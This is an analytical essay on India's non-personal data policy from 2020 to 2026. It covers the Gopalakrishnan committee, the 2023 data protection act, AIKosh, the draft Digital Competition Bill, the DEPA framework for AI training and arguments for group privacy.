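Access Now wanted anonymised data to remain under the Data Protection Authority, and cited research in which a model correctly re-identified 99.98% of people from 15 demographic attributes. The committee's revised report instead proposed to separate the laws on personal and non-personal data completely, which strengthened Access Now's objection in one respect. If someone re-identified the passengers in a shared set of trip records, the personal data bill would apply again, but by then every organisation that had used the dataset might have a copy. Paragraph 8.15 would also protect organisations from liability for a vulnerability if they fixed it quickly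 and followed agreed standards, even though the fix would not recover the copies.

Access Now praised the decision to focus on the public good but warned that it left companies free to trade anonymised data with one another without supervision. This may overstate the gap, since paragraph 7.4 requires every custodian to prevent harm from re-identification, and the Authority's functions include addressing it. However, Nair and colleagues noted that the committee did not say whether the Authority could impose penalties.

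Rules for requests by the state were a clearer omission. The committee said that existing regulations already covered data for national security, policing and similar "sovereign" purposes, so it proposed nothing new. Its examples included crime mapping and measures to anticipate crime. Under paragraph 8.1, the Authority would not rule on whether such requests were valid, and Access Now asked who would. Bailey and colleagues had raised the risk of greater surveillance in the first round, and Rathi and colleagues had asked that the police be required to get a court's permission. The committee did not adopt this requirement, and in January 2021 India still had no general data protection law to restrain the agencies making the requests.

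## From a proposed law to datasets for AI, 2021 to 2026

The Indian government never turned the committee's plan into a law. A parliamentary committee took up part of it in 2021, but the act Parliament passed in 2023 covers only personal data. The ministry planned a platform where government departments would publish datasets for AI developers, and where companies could voluntarily add their own. By late 2026 such a platform existed, and India still had no general law requiring private companies to share non-personal data.

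| Measure | Did it cover non-personal data? | Did companies have to share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Data Protection Bill, 2021 | Yes, alongside personal data | Only if the central government ordered them to |
| Draft Data Accessibility and Use Policy, February 2022 | Yes, in the public sector | No |
| Draft National Data Governance Framework Policy, May 2022 | Yes | No |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | No | No |
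| AIKosh datasets platform, March 2025 | Yes | No |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, November 2025 | No | No |
| Draft framework for AI training, October 2026 | Yes, mainly de-identified records | No |

### How the law came to cover only personal data

In December 2020 the Gopalakrishnan committee asked Parliament to take non-personal data out of the Personal Data Protection Bill. The joint parliamentary committee examining the bill instead produced a draft in 2021 that, as Sukriti and Srivastava point out, governed both personal and non-personal data. The draft kept the central government's power to demand anonymised and other non-personal data, but gave start-ups and trustees no right to request any.

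One advantage of a single law was that the same regulator would have been responsible for an anonymised dataset before and after anyone re-identified the people in it. The government withdrew the draft in August 2022. A month later MediaNama (2022), a news site that covers technology policy, mentioned rumours that the government might regulate non-personal data separately.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 defines personal data as data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". It has no equivalent of Clause 91, and it omits the right to opt out of anonymisation that the Gopalakrishnan committee had wanted. Once a company has thoroughly anonymised its records, the Act neither requires it to share them nor limits what it does with them.

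The government issued rules under the Act in November 2025 and was still preparing to enforce it in March 2026. CCG had commented on a draft of the rules in *Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. The summary mentions children's data, notices, retention, exemptions for state agencies and the intermediaries that will manage people's consent, all of which concern personal data.

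### The draft policies of 2022

In February 2022 the ministry took a different approach with a draft Data Accessibility and Use Policy for the public sector's data. The idea of earning money from such data went back at least to the government's Economic Survey of 2019, which suggested giving private firms paid access to public datasets. Sukriti and Srivastava found that the 2022 draft did not consider privacy. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the ministry withdrew the draft several times during the consultation and finally removed it from its website. The privacy association IAPP reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for IT, said people had "misunderstood" the draft as a sharing policy.

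MeitY published its replacement, the draft *National Data Governance Framework Policy*, in May 2022. IT for Change thought the two drafts were not very different but welcomed the ministry's recognition that non-personal data was important for development.

The May draft aimed to improve the use of data within government and to build a large repository of datasets for AI research and start-ups. A new India Data Management Office, inside the ministry's Digital India Corporation, would oversee both. Every ministry would appoint a data officer and classify its datasets, and the Office would place the non-personal and anonymised ones in a collection called India Datasets. Indian researchers and start-ups could then apply for access.

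Under paragraph 6.3, private entities "will be encouraged to share such data", so the draft no longer required them to. But paragraph 2.3 would allow organisations to share non-personal data only through a platform that the Office had authorised, a restriction the committee had not proposed. Taken literally, this would let the ride-hailing company in the earlier example withhold its trip records but stop it from selling them directly to a bus operator. In *Comments to MEITY on the Draft National Data Governance Framework Policy*, Bailey, Shah and colleagues doubted that a platform with restricted access was the best way to help start-ups.

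The Office would have had wide discretion to judge whether a request was genuine, give Indian applicants priority or exclusive access, and charge fees. It would have consulted state governments and industry twice a year, but the data trustees had been dropped, leaving nobody to represent the communities whose rights had been central to the committee's plan.

Sukriti and Srivastava criticised the draft for failing to examine the privacy harms that arise when someone re-identifies anonymised data or combines datasets. The text largely supports their criticism. Its privacy section is one sentence promising that the policy's standards will ensure security and privacy, and the draft leaves the Office to write the anonymisation standards. Paragraph 6.9 lets the Office refuse access to combinations of datasets, which could reduce the risk, but it sets no test for refusal. The Office would also have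 had little control over whether applicants combined a dataset with data from elsewhere. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Take 2*, written during the consultation, also found that the draft did too little about privacy and citizens' rights.

CCG sent the ministry its own comments on the May draft, but the link that Sukriti and Srivastava give for them did not work in late 2026. The criticism above is therefore evidence of what two CCG researchers thought in 2026, not of what CCG told the ministry in 2022.

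By September 2022 the ministry had also put out draft guidelines on anonymisation. MediaNama described them as the apparent next step in India's policy on non-personal data, and reported complaints that the ministry had hardly publicised them.

### What AIKosh holds and on what terms

In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, or about ₹104 billion. According to the OECD, the mission operates under the Digital India Corporation. The ministry had planned to put the India Data Management Office under the same corporation. In the budget given in IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*, 44% of the money goes to computing capacity and less than 2% to a datasets platform.

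That platform, AIKosh, opened on 6 March 2025. The Hindu's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025) counted 316 datasets, most of them for building or checking translation tools for Indian languages. By February 2026 AIKosh had 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models from 20 sectors, according to PIB, the government's press office. The number of datasets is a poor measure of how much a developer could build with them, because a short table and a large archive of speech each count as one.

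MeitY's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), the minister's answer to a parliamentary question, sets out AIKosh's terms. AIKosh provides non-personal data for building AI applications and does not sell it. It accepts data from outside government, and under a 2012 policy "data owners" decide who may have access. Contributors therefore control access, although the committee had wanted communities to hold rights in data about them. The ride-hailing company's trip records would be on AIKosh only if the company chose to upload them.

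The member of parliament had also asked about data protection standards. The minister replied that AIKosh protects its users' information and complies with the "Data Protection Bill", although Parliament had passed the Act in 2023. The minister did not mention the risk that someone might re-identify people in the datasets.

Officials were still looking for more data in August 2026, when they met companies, academics and start-ups at an AIKosh workshop to discuss how to make it available, according to Odisha Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India’s AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026). The power ministry was preparing common standards for scattered electricity datasets, partly to spread the use of AI in the sector, according to Business Standard's *National electricity data sharing norms to be launched soon* (2026).

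The government also returned to data trusts. IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said industry representatives had suggested the idea. Each trust would host datasets from one sector and supply them to start-ups, researchers and companies under defined usage policies. A pilot fits CCG's advice to test data trusts before introducing them widely. But CCG's doubt from 2020 also applies, because the proposal describes a safe place to store and supply data and does not mention a duty to act for the people the data came from.

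BHASHINI, the government's language AI programme, found that no digital data existed for many Indian languages, so a data-sharing rule would not have helped with those. It sent people into the field with pictures to record spoken descriptions and translations, its chief executive recalled in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). BHASHINI now relies on voluntary contributions and on campaigns by state governments, some of which pay contributors.

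### Competition law and access to data

Burman had asked in 2020 why competition law could not deal with the power that comes from data. In early 2024, a government committee proposed a new competition law, the draft Digital Competition Bill. It would let the Competition Commission designate very large digital firms and impose duties on them before anyone proved harm.

Several of these duties concern data. According to CCIA's *India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), a designated firm would face limits on using non-public data about the businesses that sell through its platform, and would have to let users move their data and let other services work with its services. It would also need users' explicit consent before combining their personal data across services or giving third parties access to it, as Trilegal's *Digital Tug of law* (2025) explains. These duties are close to what Nigam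 had recommended instead of relying on data sharing alone. None of them would give the minibus start-up a copy of the ride-hailing company's records, though passengers might be able to take their own trip histories to the start-up.

The bill has made little progress. In August 2025, Bhandari (2025) called it "recently withdrawn" in *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*. But that month the government told Parliament that it needed more market studies before proceeding, according to an answer on the legal website TaxGuru. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the bill, expected the main study to finish around October 2026 and thought a new draft could follow between December and February.

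CCIA objects that the government is considering higher thresholds so that the law would apply mainly to American firms. The 2024 draft set one threshold at ₹4,000 crore of turnover in India, and the study tested figures as high as ₹50,000 crore. CCIA has an interest in this argument, but it cites Indian press reports that the aim is to exempt domestic platforms, including the ride-hailing company Ola. If so, an Indian company could dominate a city's ride-hailing market without having any of the new duties.

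The Competition Commission's 2025 report on AI found that the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled about 46% of the market for AI data services, and recommended open data repositories to make entry easier. The India Forum's *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India* (2026), by a researcher at IT for Change, accepts that such repositories are necessary but says they are not enough without stronger law. AIKosh can reduce a start-up's costs, but it does not change the terms on which the start-up buys computing power from a much larger company.

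### Training AI without handing over the data

On 30 October 2026 the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, presented a handbook for a draft framework called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. Kris Gopalakrishnan also spoke. The framework would let developers train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies without receiving the raw data, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

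The committee's plan would have moved data to whoever requested it. DEPA instead sends the model to the data, as the government's principal scientific adviser said in Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). A hospital and a developer first agree on an electronic contract that software can enforce. The developer then trains the model inside an isolated computing environment. According to *DEPA-Training*, by iSPIRT, the think tank that helped design the system, this environment can provide cryptographic proof that it is running as promised.

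The final safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy but less accurate results.

The handbook concludes that "simple anonymization won't work", because people can be re-identified and the data loses much of its usefulness. The committee's sharing rules depended on the assumption that it would work. Kakkar and Singh had raised the risk of re-identification in connection with AI training. DEPA also avoids the problem of recalling copies of the data, since recipients never get any.

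It is less clear that competitors would use DEPA. The minibus start-up could train a demand forecast on the ride-hailing company's records without seeing any individual trip, but the company would have to agree, and the forecast would still help a rival. The handbook lists an unfavourable balance of costs and benefits among the barriers to sharing. DEPA reduces the privacy risk but not the commercial risk, so it may be enough for a hospital that has no reason to fear competition from the developer.

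### Whether policy had stalled

Sukriti and Srivastava wrote in March 2026 that India had seen no new policy developments on the subject since the drafts of 2022. This was correct if they meant a general law on non-personal data or group privacy, but too broad if they meant data policy as a whole. The anonymisation guidelines came after the May 2022 draft, and by the time they wrote, the government had also approved the IndiaAI Mission and opened AIKosh. The DEPA handbook and the data trust proposal came later in 2026.

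Two months earlier, Mishra and Agarwal had included data-sharing platforms in their account and so described a framework that was still emerging. They found that it treated non-personal data mainly as a national economic resource and consisted largely of government policies, whereas the European Union had passed binding laws. They criticised its weak privacy protection and the unclear role of data intermediaries, and wanted a rights-based approach with clear accountability.

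Both pairs of researchers identify the same gap. A ministry can build a platform without legislation and change its terms quickly, but people harmed by a dataset need a right they can enforce and someone to enforce it against. Mishra and Agarwal also warn against giving the government too much power to compel sharing. This warning applies more to the 2020 and 2021 proposals than to AIKosh or DEPA, which rely on voluntary participation.

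### Inferences about groups

Sukriti and Srivastava argue that a law based on individual consent misses much of the harm that data can do. The 2023 Act generally requires an organisation to tell a person what data it wants and why, and to get her agreement. But an organisation can find patterns in combined data about many people, often without names, and apply them to people who never supplied any data. Under Delhi's predictive policing system, for instance, residents of a hotspot could not have avoided the extra police attention by refusing consent.

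The argument is weaker for another of their examples, online advertising, in which platforms infer sensitive traits and show people different offers or prices. The platform attaches the inference to a particular account, so a regulator could treat it as personal data. Unlike the 2019 bill, the 2023 Act does not mention inferences in its definition of personal data, but Sukriti and Srivastava accept that the definition might allow a broad reading.

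Differential privacy would not have helped in Delhi, because it preserves patterns across the population, and those patterns were what the police used.

They first propose recognising group privacy. They base this on the Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which made privacy a fundamental right and, in their view, arguably obliges the state to create the conditions for it. A court could apply this reasoning more easily to the police than to a private lender, because constitutional rights mainly bind the state.

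They also suggest learning from the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, whether or not the data is personal. This approach suits the problem better than a law that depends on identifying someone. But India could not simply copy the European categories. The EU bans only certain predictions about whether an individual will commit a crime, so a map of crime hotspots would probably fall outside the ban, and Indian legislators would have to name such systems themselves.

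The third proposal, a "right to reasonable inferences", comes from the scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. An organisation would have to explain why its data is a valid basis for an inference, why the inference is appropriate for the decision, and whether its methods are reliable. Sukriti and Srivastava want organisations to disclose this before processing any data, even if nobody has proved harm.

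This would have addressed the weakness in the Delhi system, because the police would have had to explain why emergency calls and recorded crime were a fair measure of where crime happens. But it would be too broad as a rule for all data processing. A shop forecasting umbrella sales would have to give the same kind of explanation, and analysts often do not know what they will infer until they have examined the data. It would be more practical to require the explanation before an organisation uses an inference in a decision with serious consequences, such as where to send police or whom to refuse a loan.
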